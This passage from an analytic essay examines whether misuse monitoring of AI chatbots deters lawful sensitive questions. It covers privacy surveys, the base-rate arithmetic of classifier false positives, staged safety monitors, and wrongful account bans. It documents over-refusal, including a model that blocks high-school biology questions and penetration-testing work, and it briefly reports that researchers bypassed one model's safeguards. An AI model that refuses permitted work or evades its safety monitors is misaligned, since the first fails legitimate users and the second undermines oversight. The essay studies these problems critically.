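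The panel always came second, so some of the change may reflect practice. The sample is also tiny, and the secrets weren't the students' own. *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026), by the same researchers, appears to cover the same ten students, so the two papers amount to one piece of evidence. It adds that the students had answered questions about protecting sensitive information at least a week before the first session. If these are the same students, their lack of concern in that session is more striking, because they had recently had reason to think about the subject.

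The students edited their messages but still did the tasks, so the reminder protected details without silencing questions.

### Why cautious people still confide

The apparent contradiction arises partly because the categories are broad. A man who asks ChatGPT about his cholesterol but not about his drinking still counts among the 47% who discuss health.

The value of the answer also matters. In the Pew survey, 18% of American adults, or about half of those who use chatbots for health, used them to get information on matters they were uncomfortable talking about. Someone ashamed to raise a problem with a doctor can use a chatbot to avoid the observer they fear most, and the company's reviewers may seem a remote risk. Chatbots could therefore increase the number of sensitive questions people ask overall, even if monitoring deters some.

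DuckDuckGo's *Survey* suggests the same, but the search company offers its own private chatbot service and benefits when people distrust its rivals. The survey covered 1,944 US adults in June 2026, with quotas for age, gender and region but no weighting. Among AI users, 32% had told a chatbot something they had kept from a friend, parent, colleague or medical professional.

Many of these people may not know who can read what they type, which would explain a good deal of their openness. DuckDuckGo asked its respondents about six facts of this kind, including that employees can review conversations and that employers can access work accounts. Only 25% knew that law enforcement can subpoena AI chats, and 43% knew none of the six facts. Even among self-described active AI users, about a third knew none. DuckDuckGo does have a reason to emphasise this ignorance.

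Others know about the risks but don't think about them while typing, as the students' first session suggests. A chatbot's manner can make this more likely. In *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (2026), almost all participants reported sharing more, including details about grief and trauma, when a chatbot seemed to understand them. Most took no steps to protect their privacy. A few avoided voice conversations because they found it too easy to get absorbed and reveal more than they intended.

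Some users have given up on protecting their privacy. Malki and colleagues found participants who were cynical about privacy or overwhelmed by the technology. If a user believes the company already knows everything about her, asking one more question seems to make no difference. A survey of behaviour would not distinguish her from someone who doesn't care about privacy.

These explanations lead to different predictions about what would happen if monitoring became more visible. Users who don't know or think about it now might become noticeably more guarded. Users who are resigned to it, or who have decided that the answer is worth the risk, would mostly carry on. The surveys don't show how many people belong to each group, so a company can't use the 82% or the 47% to estimate how many questions it would lose by publicising its monitoring.

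### The missing test of misuse monitoring

The closest evidence of people fearing misuse monitoring comes from interviews about reproductive health. In *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026), nine women worried about government access to their conversations, including those about abortion. Some thought that keywords or their location could get a prompt flagged as criminal. One feared a false positive, in which she had a miscarriage and was told, "Oh, no, you definitely had an abortion!" Other participants expected such conversations to be treated like any others, or thought that ordinary questions about sexual health carried little risk.

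These women described a system much like a misuse classifier, but they feared being watched by the state. Their concerns also don't show how many questions they held back. The table shows what researchers measured in each study of AI users, and which observers the researchers asked about or the participants mentioned.

| Study | What the researchers measured | Possible observer |
|---|---|---|
| Tran and colleagues | Attitudes; past use as reported by participants | Companies, including those that train AI; government; hospitals; insurers; researchers |
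| Malki and colleagues | Attitudes; willingness to share; past behaviour as reported by participants | Companies that train AI; outsiders who extract data from a model |
| Gumusel and colleagues | Attitudes; reluctance to share | The chatbot's provider |
| Pew Research Center | Attitudes; past use as reported by participants | None specified |
| DuckDuckGo | Knowledge; attitudes; past disclosure as reported by participants | Companies that train AI; human reviewers; courts and police; employers |
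| Hadi Nezhad and colleagues | Observed behaviour with invented data | The chatbot's provider, through training and memory |
| *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* | Attitudes | Government, through flagged prompts |
| *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* | Past behaviour as reported by participants | None specified |

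None of these studies isolates the effect of misuse monitoring, and there may be no published study that does. Researchers would have to vary what they tell users about scanning while keeping training, storage and legal access the same. Otherwise, a user who holds back could be worried about any of the observers in the table. Most of the evidence concerns model training.

### From a government to a company that can ban users

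Penney's survey is the most direct comparison of government and company monitoring, and it suggests that company monitoring deters people less. The gap was 17 percentage points for speech and 13 for searching. Penney suggests that people expect a company to look after narrow commercial interests, while a government watches more widely and can use force. Tran and colleagues found no gap in 2025, but they asked how people felt about conversations that someone had already received, not what they would avoid typing.

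An AI company that enforces a usage policy doesn't quite match Penney's category of an internet company that monitors activity. His scenario involved no penalty, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic do penalize users. The possibility of a police referral also makes it much less reassuring that the observer is only a company. Findings about government surveillance may therefore apply quite well to users who know about referrals and fear arrest.

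OpenAI can take away a user's ChatGPT account and years of saved work, a threat the NSA can't make about someone's search engine. But a banned user can usually switch to Claude or Gemini, while someone who fears prosecution has no such alternative. The threat of a ban should therefore affect people who depend on one product the most, and occasional users with several alternatives the least.

OpenAI also contacts the people it penalises, so a ChatGPT user may get a warning addressed to them by name. Hardly any internet users received a letter from the NSA after 2013, so their fear of it had to come from the news. In Penney's survey, the closest equivalent to OpenAI's warning was a personal legal notice, which deterred more people from speaking than government monitoring did. A warning from OpenAI carries less weight than a legal threat, so its effect is probably smaller, but it would affect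 people who already have reason to think someone is reading their conversations.

Warnings can also affect people who never receive one. In Penney's survey, a notice sent to a friend made more people careful about searching than monitoring by a company did. The notice concerned illegal downloads, which people look for by searching, so this result may overstate how far caution would spread to lawful questions. Still, a friend's post about losing an account after asking about medication might deter more people than the policy page that explains the rule.

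Penney also asked what people would do if they thought the notice was mistaken. 34% would challenge it, 36% would not, and 30% didn't know. Among those who would not or weren't sure, 81% cited the cost of a legal challenge and 53% wanted to avoid trouble. An appeal to an AI company is free, so more users might try it, but those who want to avoid trouble may accept a mistaken warning and stop asking about the subject. The company would then have no complaint to alert it to the possible mistake.

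## Wrongful flags and account bans

Most conversations that a misuse classifier flags are probably harmless, even if the classifier is very accurate. Serious misuse is so rare that a small error rate on harmless conversations produces far more false flags than there are dangerous conversations. How much this affects a nurse or a novelist depends on what happens after a flag, and on whether the errors are spread evenly across users or concentrated in a few occupations.

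### Why most flags are wrong

In a hypothetical example, an assistant handles 100 million conversations, and 1,000 of them, or 1 in 100,000, are dangerous. Its classifier catches 99% of the dangerous conversations and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. The result is 990 correct flags and about 100,000 false ones, so only about 1% of flags are correct.

In general, let $\pi$ be the base rate, $s$ the share of dangerous conversations that the classifier catches, and $f$ the share of harmless ones that it flags. The share of flags that are right is

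$$\frac{\pi s}{\pi s + (1-\pi) f}.$$

Catching every dangerous conversation would add ten correct flags and barely change the share of flags that are correct. For half the flags to be correct, the false-positive rate $f$ would have to fall a hundredfold, to about 1 in 100,000. The company could truthfully call its classifier 99.9% accurate even though nearly everyone it flags is innocent.

A second check helps a great deal. Suppose another classifier examines every flagged conversation and keeps 95% of the correct flags but only 2% of the false ones. Human reviewers then read the remaining conversations and uphold 95% of the correct flags and 5% of the false ones.

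| After this stage | Dangerous conversations still flagged | Harmless conversations still flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| First classifier | 990 | about 100,000 | 1% |
| Second classifier | 941 | 2,000 | 32% |
| Human review | 893 | 100 | 90% |

The second classifier filters out about 98,000 harmless conversations before human review, along with about 50 dangerous ones. Without it, reviewers would have to read all 101,000 flagged conversations and, at the same error rate, would uphold about 5,000 false flags.

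Human review saves most of the remaining innocent users from a penalty, but only after a stranger has read what 2,000 of them wrote. Users who fear a ban should welcome this review, but it harms those who mainly fear being read, even when the reviewer dismisses the flag.

In practice, the second classifier might clear far fewer harmless messages than in this example, because messages that one classifier wrongly flags tend to be the ones another would wrongly flag too. It helps if the two classifiers work differently enough to make different mistakes.

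### What the companies have measured

Deployed systems already work in stages. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe one that Anthropic built to stop Claude from helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A probe, a simple formula applied to the model's internal activity, scores every exchange as Claude writes. It averages over neighbouring words, so a single alarming word such as "lethal" shouldn't trigger it. If the score is high, a separate classifier also scores the exchange, and the system combines the two scores. The team found that errors by the probe and the classifier were more independent of each other than errors by two separate classifiers.

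A shadow deployment in December 2025 tested the system on real queries to Claude Sonnet 4.5. This normally means that a system scores messages without acting on them. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the second stage, and the system flagged 0.05%. The second stage therefore cleared about 99% of the messages it received, and nobody had to read them. The low flag rate doesn't seem to result from missed misuse, because testers spent about 1,700 hours attacking the system and found one serious weakness.

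A rate of 0.05% is one query in 2,000. If one query in 100,000 were a real attempt to build such a weapon, at least 98% of the flags would still be wrong.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a similar design. A fast classifier first checks whether a message concerns biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. If it does, a second model judges the reply and blocks it if the risk is too high. The second model must therefore check replies to a virologist far more often than replies to a tax adviser.

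Published error rates vary widely, mainly because they measure shares of different things. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's first paper on its method, reported a share of conversations. When the company launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it reported a share of sessions. An anonymous tester then gave the model 120 exam questions for *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, and the biosecurity group SecureBio tested GPT-6 Astra for OpenAI.

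| Source | Published rate | Share of what | Lawful specialist queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Constitutional Classifiers* | 0.38% extra refusals | 5,000 random Claude.ai conversations | No separate figure |
| Cunningham and colleagues | 0.05% flagged | Real queries, counting right and wrong flags together | The probe flagged harmless science more often than the other classifiers; no figure for the whole system |
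| Anthropic, on Fable 5 | Under 5% | Sessions, counting right and wrong blocks together | No separate figure |
| *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* | 36% blocked | Harmless exam questions in eight subjects | Textbook questions only |
| OpenAI, on GPT-6 Astra | 4.7% refused | Harmless requests in SecureBio's biology test | Biology only |

All five rates measure refusals or blocks, so they don't show how often users are wrongly warned or banned.

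The fall from 0.38% to 0.05% also overstates the improvement. The older figure amounts to about 19 conversations, and a conversation with several messages has several chances to trigger a refusal. When Cunningham and colleagues built their own version of the older design, it refused only 0.073% of real queries.

Fable 5's figure is much higher, partly by Anthropic's choice. When one of the model's classifiers fires, a less capable model answers instead. The Hacker News (2026), a security news site, pointed out that the 5% includes every such switch, so it is an upper limit on the disruption and not a false-positive rate. But in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged setting its cybersecurity classifiers to trigger on "a set of requests that we know are likely benign". It calls this a safety margin and made it larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

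Outside pressure then raised the error rate. On 12 June, the US government put export controls on the model after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed its safeguards and used it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic found that weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, but it still trained a new classifier that blocks the researchers' technique more than 99% of the time. The new classifier also flags harmless coding and debugging more often. The safeguard failure took the model off the market for over two weeks, and a company faces no comparable penalty for blocking too many programmers.

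The anonymous tester found that a wide margin can extend to high-school questions. Fable 5 blocked all 15 questions in high-school biology, including one about natural selection among giraffes, and 11 of 15 in virology. It also blocked 9 of 15 in college chemistry and 8 of 15 in college medicine, but none in computer security, mathematics, philosophy or econometrics. The older Claude Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions. With only 15 questions per subject, the exact rates mean little, and the true rate in computer security could be 10% or more. But the block on the giraffe question was almost certainly a false positive. The tester was using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which showed each block as an error message suggesting that the request violated the usage policy. A student who gets that message after asking an ordinary biology question might well wonder what else is forbidden.

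Anthropic rewrote the rules for Fable 5's biology classifier and retrained it in August. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that biology questions now trigger about 85% fewer switches to the weaker model. Fable 5's successor, Fable 5.1, also has fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, though Anthropic still expects it to block some harmless requests.

SecureBio found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra refused 82.9% of the biology requests it should have refused, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Refusals of harmless requests also rose, from 1% to 4.7%. The test counts evasive answers from the model as well as blocks by the monitor, so some of the increase may come from the model over-refusing.

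### Who is most exposed

An average over all users is a poor estimate of how often specialists are wrongly flagged. If all 100,000 false flags in the invented example came from the 1% of conversations that deal with poisons, hacking or violence, the classifier would flag one in ten of those conversations. Someone who had 20 of them a month could expect two false flags in that time. Most other users would never have one.

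Security researchers face the most explicit restrictions. In its account of Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic lists penetration testing, in which a company pays someone to attack its own systems, among the activities it expects to block. It acknowledges that this is everyday professional work, but the work's legitimacy depends on the client's permission, which a classifier can't detect. Because Anthropic intends these blocks, they don't count as false positives, and penetration testers would still be blocked even if the false-positive rate were zero.

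OpenAI measured a similar loss. Under its ordinary safeguards, GPT-6 Astra completed 2.4% of test tasks that involved writing a demonstration exploit, which defenders use to check whether a flaw is dangerous. It completed 92% with the access OpenAI gives verified defenders.

After the August update, Fable 5 still passed requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model, and Anthropic conceded that it wasn't yet usable for professional biology research. The company gives the example of captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. Clinicians did better, because the update was meant to allow more clinical tasks and questions about symptoms and lab results. A nurse's question about a lethal dose of morphine is both clinical work and toxicology, so Fable 5 might answer it or pass it to the weaker model.

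Journalists should have little trouble with general questions about hacking, since Anthropic intends to allow news and high-level descriptions. But dark web research falls in a category where Anthropic blocks "a large fraction" of requests, even though it considers them low-risk. A reporter investigating a dark web market for stolen data would be much more likely to be blocked than one who wanted a summary of a recent attack.

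Fiction writers' risk of being wrongly flagged is harder to assess, because none of the published rates covers stories. OpenAI's system combines safety signals across conversations, since a single message often doesn't reveal that someone intends violence or self-harm. This makes sense for identifying a person who is slowly becoming dangerous, but it could work against a novelist who spends six months writing about a murder, because that also produces a long series of violent conversations. The wider context could equally help the novelist if it makes clear that the conversations are for a book.

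A wrongful flag can also have consequences short of a ban. OpenAI may add monitoring to an account it is concerned about, or switch the account to a setting in which the model refuses more requests. A wrongly flagged researcher could find ChatGPT less helpful without knowing why. OpenAI calls account enforcement "a coarse tool" in subjects with both good and bad uses, and accepts that its systems may flag valuable defensive work.

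### The "cyber abuse" complaints

Several people have used OpenAI's community forum to dispute bans for "cyber abuse". In *Cyber Abuse deactivation appears to be a classifier false positive*, a recruiter describes pasting candidates' résumés into ChatGPT to screen them for jobs in offensive security, where staff attack systems to test them. OpenAI closed the account and rejected the appeal. The recruiter had seen the same rejection message in other users' posts and concluded that no person had reviewed the case.

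*Codex "Cyber Abuse" False Positive* was written by a developer whose account OpenAI closed on 21 June 2026. The developer's team had been using Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to scan its own app and server for weaknesses. OpenAI rejected an appeal against the closure.

Both stories are plausible. A résumé for such a job contains many hacking terms, and OpenAI's rules prohibit breaching "another's system", which suggests that people may test their own systems. But OpenAI would struggle to confirm from a conversation who owns a server. The posts also give only one side. Neither poster can know which messages led to the ban, and someone who had attacked a stranger's server could have written much the same post. A standard rejection message doesn't show whether a person reviewed the case, since human reviewers can send form letters too.

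OpenAI closed some accounts by mistake. In *Account Deactivated*, a user asked about reports of a bug that had closed accounts the previous week. Someone apparently from OpenAI's support staff confirmed that "a known issue" had closed some accounts incorrectly, and replied that the company had fixed it and that anyone still locked out should open a support ticket. In a separate thread, also titled *Account Deactivated*, another user reported losing access. The user said OpenAI admitted the error and promised to restore the account, but never did.

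The bug means that a user who insists a ban was a mistake is sometimes right, and that fixing the cause doesn't necessarily restore every account. But a bug is different from a classifier that misreads a résumé, and the reply didn't include the number of accounts involved or connect the problem to cyber abuse. It doesn't show that the recruiter or the developer was right.

### Notice, appeal and reversal

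OpenAI sometimes sends a warning before it bans an account. It says a warning leaves the account open and gives the user a chance to change course, and that users can appeal it. It tells banned users to appeal through the link in the notification email, or through an online form if they can't get to the email. It asks for their account details and any relevant context, and reverses the penalty if the appeal succeeds. OpenAI also warns that misusing the complaints process, such as by sending clearly unfounded notices, may lead to action, which could discourage a nervous user with a good case from appealing.

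Anthropic also warns users when it believes their prompts break the rules, and they can dispute a warning by email. To appeal a ban, they must log in to the banned account and fill in a form. Anthropic says its replies are taking longer than usual. Banned consumer users can export their data without contacting the company, although it may restrict the export depending on the violation. Being able to export makes a wrongful ban less harmful, because users can keep their work even if they lose the account.

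Neither company promises in its appeal instructions to identify the message that led to the ban. The recruiter had to guess that it was the résumés. Users who guess wrong will explain the wrong conversation, and if they get their account back, they won't know what to avoid.

Anthropic publishes totals for bans and appeals. The table combines Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) with two later reports from Anthropic and Anthropic.

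| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Successful share of appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic reversed about 230 bans a day. Appeals were about three times as likely to succeed as they had been six months earlier. The totals don't show whether this was because Anthropic made more mistakes, reviewed appeals more generously, or banned more people under rules that were easy to misapply, such as those on location.

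The totals don't give an error rate either. The 42,000 reversals amount to 0.4% of bans in that period, but only about 3.5% of bans were appealed. Few of the unappealed bans were mistakes if most of the closed accounts belonged to spammers who opened new ones, but the number of wrongful bans could be several times 42,000 if many belonged to ordinary people who gave up. The totals also don't show how many of the 42,000 reversals involved people who had asked a lawful question about a sensitive subject.

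The main figures on OpenAI's transparency page don't include bans or successful appeals. European law requires some reporting on moderation, complaints and the use of automated tools, and OpenAI's Irish company publishes a report under that law. Anthropic's equivalent report covers only certain features of Claude.

### How one ban deters people nobody has flagged

Suppose another recruiter pastes résumés into ChatGPT and thinks each one has a 1 in 100,000 chance of getting her account banned. The account is worth \$5,000 to her, so the expected cost per résumé is 5 cents, much less than the value of the time she saves. Then she reads the forum post and raises her estimate to 1 in 500. The expected cost is now \$10, so she goes back to reading résumés herself, even though OpenAI has not flagged her or changed anything.

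Her reaction may be reasonable. The post may be her only evidence about people in her job, and the average rate of false flags across all users wouldn't reassure her much, because they are probably more common in work like hers. But her evidence is one-sided, because recruiters who paste résumés every day without trouble have no reason to post about it, and a user who gets an account back may never return to the thread to say so.

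Her estimate could therefore be far too high, and it would probably stay too high, because once she stops pasting résumés she has no new experience of her own to correct it. The post could also make her avoid more than she needs to. Its author was guessing about the cause, so she may stop asking about security jobs when the real trigger was something else.

Forum posts can't show how many people react as she does. View counts include curious readers who would never have pasted a résumé, and omit people who heard the story from a colleague. Some people who reply that they have stopped using ChatGPT will keep using it or ask Claude instead. Those who silently drop a subject leave no record. If 10,000 security workers read the recruiter's post, the thread would look the same whether the ban led 2% of them (200 people) to give up a lawful use or 0.1% (ten people).

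## How to measure deterrence in an AI product

OpenAI stores what its users typed before and after, so it could learn far more about how many recruiters stopped pasting résumés than anyone could from a forum thread. But it has no record of questions that nobody sent, so researchers have to estimate how many are missing by finding other users, topics or dates that indicate what people would have asked.

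### What to count

Take a group of users over some period. Let $N_0$ be the number of lawful, sensitive questions they would have asked an assistant in the counterfactual, $N_1$ the number they did ask, and $M$ the number they took elsewhere and got answered. The loss from deterrence, net of displacement, is

$$L = (N_0 - N_1) - M.$$

Suppose nurses would have asked Claude 10,000 questions about dangerous doses in a month but asked only 9,500, and a pharmacist or drug reference answered 350 of the other 500. The net loss is 150 questions, or 1.5% of the original 10,000. Anthropic's logs would contain only the 9,500 questions the nurses asked Claude.

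Researchers have to say whether their counterfactual is users who don't know about the monitoring or users whom nobody monitors. The two groups might ask much the same questions, but a company can create the first situation far more easily. Questions that are missing because a company banned the user don't belong in $L$, since that user couldn't choose whether to ask them.

Some of the missing questions may have come from would-be poisoners rather than nurses, but researchers can often estimate the largest share of the drop that poisoners could explain. If would-be poisoners ask 1% of these questions and the total drops by 5%, lawful users account for at least four-fifths of the drop, even if every poisoner has stopped asking.

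To detect conformity as well as silence, researchers would also need to record whether people ask for evidence against a view and whether they include details such as their own symptoms.

### Random assignment of notices

A company could choose accounts at random and show them a notice that software scans conversations, that staff may read flagged ones and that the company may report threats to the police. The remaining accounts would get an equally long notice about something harmless, such as a new feature, so that both groups are interrupted. The company would then compare the sensitive questions each group asks over the next month.

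A measure of deterrence has to include users who saw the monitoring notice and left, since they may be the ones it frightened most. It should also track both the number of questions per user and each topic's share of messages. If frightened users cut their cooking and health questions by the same proportion, health's share stays the same even though they ask fewer health questions.

The comparison assumes that the notice reaches only the people assigned to it. Once users post screenshots, the control group learns about the monitoring too and the difference shrinks. A more serious weakness is that some users already knew about the monitoring. They may have stopped asking long ago, and they would be equally silent in both groups. A small difference could therefore mean that monitoring deters few people, or that it had already deterred most of the people it would deter.

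*Disclose with Care* (Li, Xiao and Li, 2026) reports a small experiment that could serve as a template, although it tested privacy controls and not monitoring. A chatbot interviewed 188 people about using AI in job interviews. One group could not edit their answers afterwards, a second could edit freely, and a third could edit and also got suggestions about which identifying details to remove. The suggestions led people to reveal fewer such details without making their answers less relevant or clear. All three groups reported similar feelings of control and confidence, so a questionnaire alone would have missed the effect.

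A company running such a trial can't see whether people take the questions they stop asking to another tool, and asking them is a poor substitute. *Tailored to you* (2026), a longitudinal experiment on personalised chatbots, adjusted for participants' outside use of AI using what each person first reported. This accounts for habits at the start but wouldn't reveal anyone who switched tools halfway through.

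### How many users a trial needs

Suppose 5% of messages are about a sensitive topic and the notice reduces that to 4.75%, a loss of one question in twenty. This is about the size of the fall in sensitive Google searches after June 2013. If each user sends one message, the number of users needed in each group is

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_{\beta})^2\,[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}.$$

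Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two shares. For a two-sided test at the usual 5% significance level, $z_{\alpha/2}$ is 1.96. For 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real, $z_{\beta}$ is 0.84. So

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times (0.0475 + 0.0452)}{0.0025^2} \approx 116{,}000.$$

The difference between the shares is squared, so halving the effect roughly quadruples the number of users.

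Twenty messages from one person provide much less evidence than one message from each of twenty people. Someone who asks about a rash usually follows up about the same rash, and all those messages depend on one decision to raise it. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) collected ChatGPT histories from 300 users, in which the average conversation had six exchanges.

Let $m$ be the number of messages per user, and $\rho$ the correlation between one user's messages, which is 0 if their topics are unrelated and 1 if they are always the same. Researchers must then multiply the number of messages they need by

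$$1 + (m-1)\rho.$$

If each user sends 20 messages and $\rho$ is 0.2, the multiplier is 4.8, so a user's 20 messages count as about four independent ones. However many messages a user sends, they count as at most $1/\rho$, or five, independent ones, so the trial needs at least 23,000 users per group.

| Invented scenario | Users needed per group |
|---|---|
| Share falls from 5% to 4.75%, one message each | 116,000 |
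| The same fall, 20 messages each, $\rho = 0.2$ | 28,000 |
| The same fall among readers of the notice, but only one user in five reads it; one message each | 3.0 million |
| A rarer topic falls from 0.5% to 0.475%, one message each | 1.2 million |

These figures hold only if everyone sends the same number of messages, but in practice a few heavy users can dominate the count. Researchers can avoid this by recording only whether each person raised the topic during the month. If 30% normally do and the notice reduces that to 28.5%, about 14,000 users per group are enough. But this measure misses anyone who drops one sensitive question and asks another.

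OpenAI could run the largest trial in the table on less than 1% of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users, but a university would need a company's help to run it.

### Policies that arrive at different times

Companies often introduce a change in one region, or for one type of account, before others. Suppose Germany gets a prominent monitoring notice in March and France gets it in June. Between February and April, health questions fall from 5.0% to 4.9% of messages in Germany but rise from 5.0% to 5.1% in France. The estimated effect of the notice is the difference between these two changes, a loss of 0.2 percentage points, which is twice the drop in Germany alone.

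This assumes that German questions would otherwise have risen as French ones did. Different school holidays or flu seasons could make that false. Comparing personal with workplace accounts is even riskier, because office use drops at holidays, when people may have more time to ask about their health. Researchers should check that the two groups' questions rose and fell together for at least a year before the change.

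*AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (Shi, Gu and Zhu, 2026) used this method to study a different change to ChatGPT. On 5 February 2025, OpenAI opened ChatGPT's web search to people without accounts. The paper compared US households that had used Gemini with those that already used ChatGPT without an account. OpenAI chose the date, so households could not decide when to join the affected group.

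Searches on Google, Bing and Yahoo did not detectably change overall, but fell by about 36% among households that had previously searched less. A study of monitoring should therefore analyze vulnerable groups separately. Researchers would have to name those groups in advance, because if they test enough groups, one will show an effect by chance.

French users might also read about the German notice and become cautious in March, which would make the estimate too small. Companies tend to change several things at once, and if one introduces stricter model limits along with the notice, over-refusal could account for part of the fall.

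Other events may also affect the comparison group. *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (2026) used Reddit's adult-content forums as its comparison while US states were passing age-check laws for adult websites. The paper lists the main laws and argues that they did not apply to Reddit, because they cover only sites where a large share of the material is sexual, typically over a third. A study of monitoring would need a similar list of laws, product changes and news stories for every region it covered.

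### Before and after a publicised case

A story such as the Florida arrest reaches everyone at about the same time, so there is no unaffected region to use as a comparison. Researchers can instead fit an interrupted time series model to a topic's daily share of conversations and look for a break when the story appeared. They must assume that, without the story, the earlier trend would have continued apart from the usual seasonal changes.

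The dispute between Penney and Salzberg over Wikipedia suggests how to make measurements of deterrence more credible. Researchers should choose the event date and the topics before looking at the data, include phone use, estimate seasonal changes from several years of records, and fit each topic separately before combining any. They also need comparison topics that follow the same seasonal pattern but that people aren't afraid to ask about. For example, questions about addiction and sprained ankles may both rise in January, but if monitoring deters people, only the addiction questions should fall after news of an arrest.

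A fall in sensitive questions in autumn 2026 would still have several possible causes. Reports about contractors reading ChatGPT conversations came out in September, the same month as the Florida arrest, and OpenAI tightened ChatGPT's limits on violence in October. News of the arrest can also hide a fall, because some people will type a fake threat to see what happens.

Trends in AI use are less stable than trends in Wikipedia reading. Karnam and colleagues found that health topics were 33% more common, and mental health topics 19% more common, with GPT-4o than with the earlier GPT-3.5. The share of conversations in which users followed at least one suggestion from ChatGPT rose from about 11% to almost 50%. A new model can therefore change what people discuss even if they are just as willing to ask about a topic as before. Counting only the first message of each conversation would remove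 much of this problem.

Researchers can also fit the same equation at dozens of dates when nothing happened. If equally large breaks appear at many of them, the break after the arrest is weak evidence of deterrence.

### Letting people admit it anonymously

People who avoided asking a chatbot about addiction may not admit it in a survey, because the admission could suggest why they wanted to ask. A list experiment avoids this problem by asking respondents how many statements on a list are true for them, but not which ones. Half the respondents, chosen at random, see three harmless statements. The others see the same three plus "In the past month, I decided not to ask a chatbot something because someone might read it." If the first group averages 1.40 and the second 1.52, about 12% of people held back a question for this reason.

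*Hidden Topics* (2026), which adapts the method to test AI models, states the method's two assumptions. The extra statement must not change how people answer the others, and people must report the total honestly. Someone for whom all four statements are true reveals the secret by answering "four", so researchers choose harmless statements that are rarely all true of the same person.

*AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau et al., 2026) provides an unusual check on the method. It surveyed 2,500 people who take paid online studies about whether they had ever used AI to help complete one. Asked directly, 11% said yes. A list experiment put the figure at 14%, which was not a statistically significant difference. But donated ChatGPT histories from 408 weekly users showed that 68% had used it on a study at least once.

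These are different groups, but 63% of the survey sample also used ChatGPT weekly. If those people resembled the donors, at least 43% of the sample had done what only 14% admitted. Some had probably forgotten a single use years earlier, or didn't think it counted. Anonymity doesn't help with either problem. Both would be worse for questions people never asked, which are easier to forget than questions they did ask. The method would also miss conformity that people are unaware of.

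The list experiment also needs many respondents. Its margin of error was about 4.5 points, compared with 2.8 for the direct question, even though it had four times as many respondents. It can't supply $N_0 - N_1$ because it counts people instead of questions. It is most useful for finding out whether ordinary surveys miss a lot of avoidance that people remember but won't admit.

### Following people from one tool to another

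None of these methods measures $M$ well. To measure it, researchers need a panel, a group of people who agree to let software record their use of assistants, search engines and websites. If a panel member stops asking ChatGPT about debt after the Florida arrest and starts searching for it on Google, they have moved the question to another service. If they no longer ask about debt on either, they may have given up.

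Switching assistants is easy because many people already use more than one. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) surveyed 237 people, who used an average of two of the seven systems it lists.

Shi and colleagues followed 45,386 households across ChatGPT and the main search engines, but their records don't include the text of prompts. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) had the text, but for only 212 people in India, who donated their ChatGPT conversations along with their Google and YouTube histories. A study of displacement would need that level of detail for tens of thousands of people.

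The main assumption is that the software covers the places where people take their questions. *The New Shape of Search* (Iannelli and Ai, 2026) linked prompts to the same people's browsing but could not track their phone apps. Iannelli and Ai, who work for a company that sells AI search analytics, treat a gap in the record as "absence of observation, never as absence of activity". A nurse who rings the pharmacist, or uses her phone because her laptop has tracking software on it, would look the same in the record as a nurse who gave up.

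The timing of searches can also mislead. Iannelli and Ai point to a companion study in which searches seemed to increase after people used an assistant, but much of the same increase appeared after randomly chosen moments when people were equally active online. A burst of Google searches after someone leaves ChatGPT may therefore only reflect how active they were online, unless the searches are about the topic they dropped.

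Panels work best when combined with randomly assigned notices. A company could assign the notices, and a separate research group could record, with participants' consent, where they went next. Recruitment would then limit the study's size, since even Shi and colleagues' panel is smaller than two groups of 28,000.

### Donors and volunteers

People who let researchers record everything they do online are not typical. Tran and colleagues found that ChatGPT users were, on average, unwilling to give a chatbot access to their search history even in return for a subscription worth \$200. The people who refuse are probably also those whom monitoring deters most.

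*Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being* gives some idea of the resulting bias. The study collected donated conversations from 237 users of Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, and compared these users with those who did not donate. Each additional point on the self-disclosure scale raised the odds of donating by about 46%. Donors also had lower well-being and were more likely to be single. The text reports that donors used the service more intensively, but the accompanying table reports the opposite.

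The study corrects for this with a Heckman model, which estimates each person's chance of donating and adjusts the results for it. The estimate uses age, gender, relationship status and length of use, but not self-disclosure, so the correction relies heavily on the model's assumptions. Donors could also remove sensitive passages before donating. If donors confide more than other users, their logs will make users in general look less inhibited than they are.

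People drop out at each step of donating their data. *Participant-Mediated Collection of Sensitive Digital Trace Data* (2026) warns that willingness to donate doesn't always lead to a completed donation, and that people who finish may differ from those who don't. Of 767 ChatGPT users who had donated their histories in an earlier study, 425 also gave Sehgal and colleagues their records of paid studies. Those who declined used ChatGPT about as much each day as those who agreed, but they may have asked it different things.

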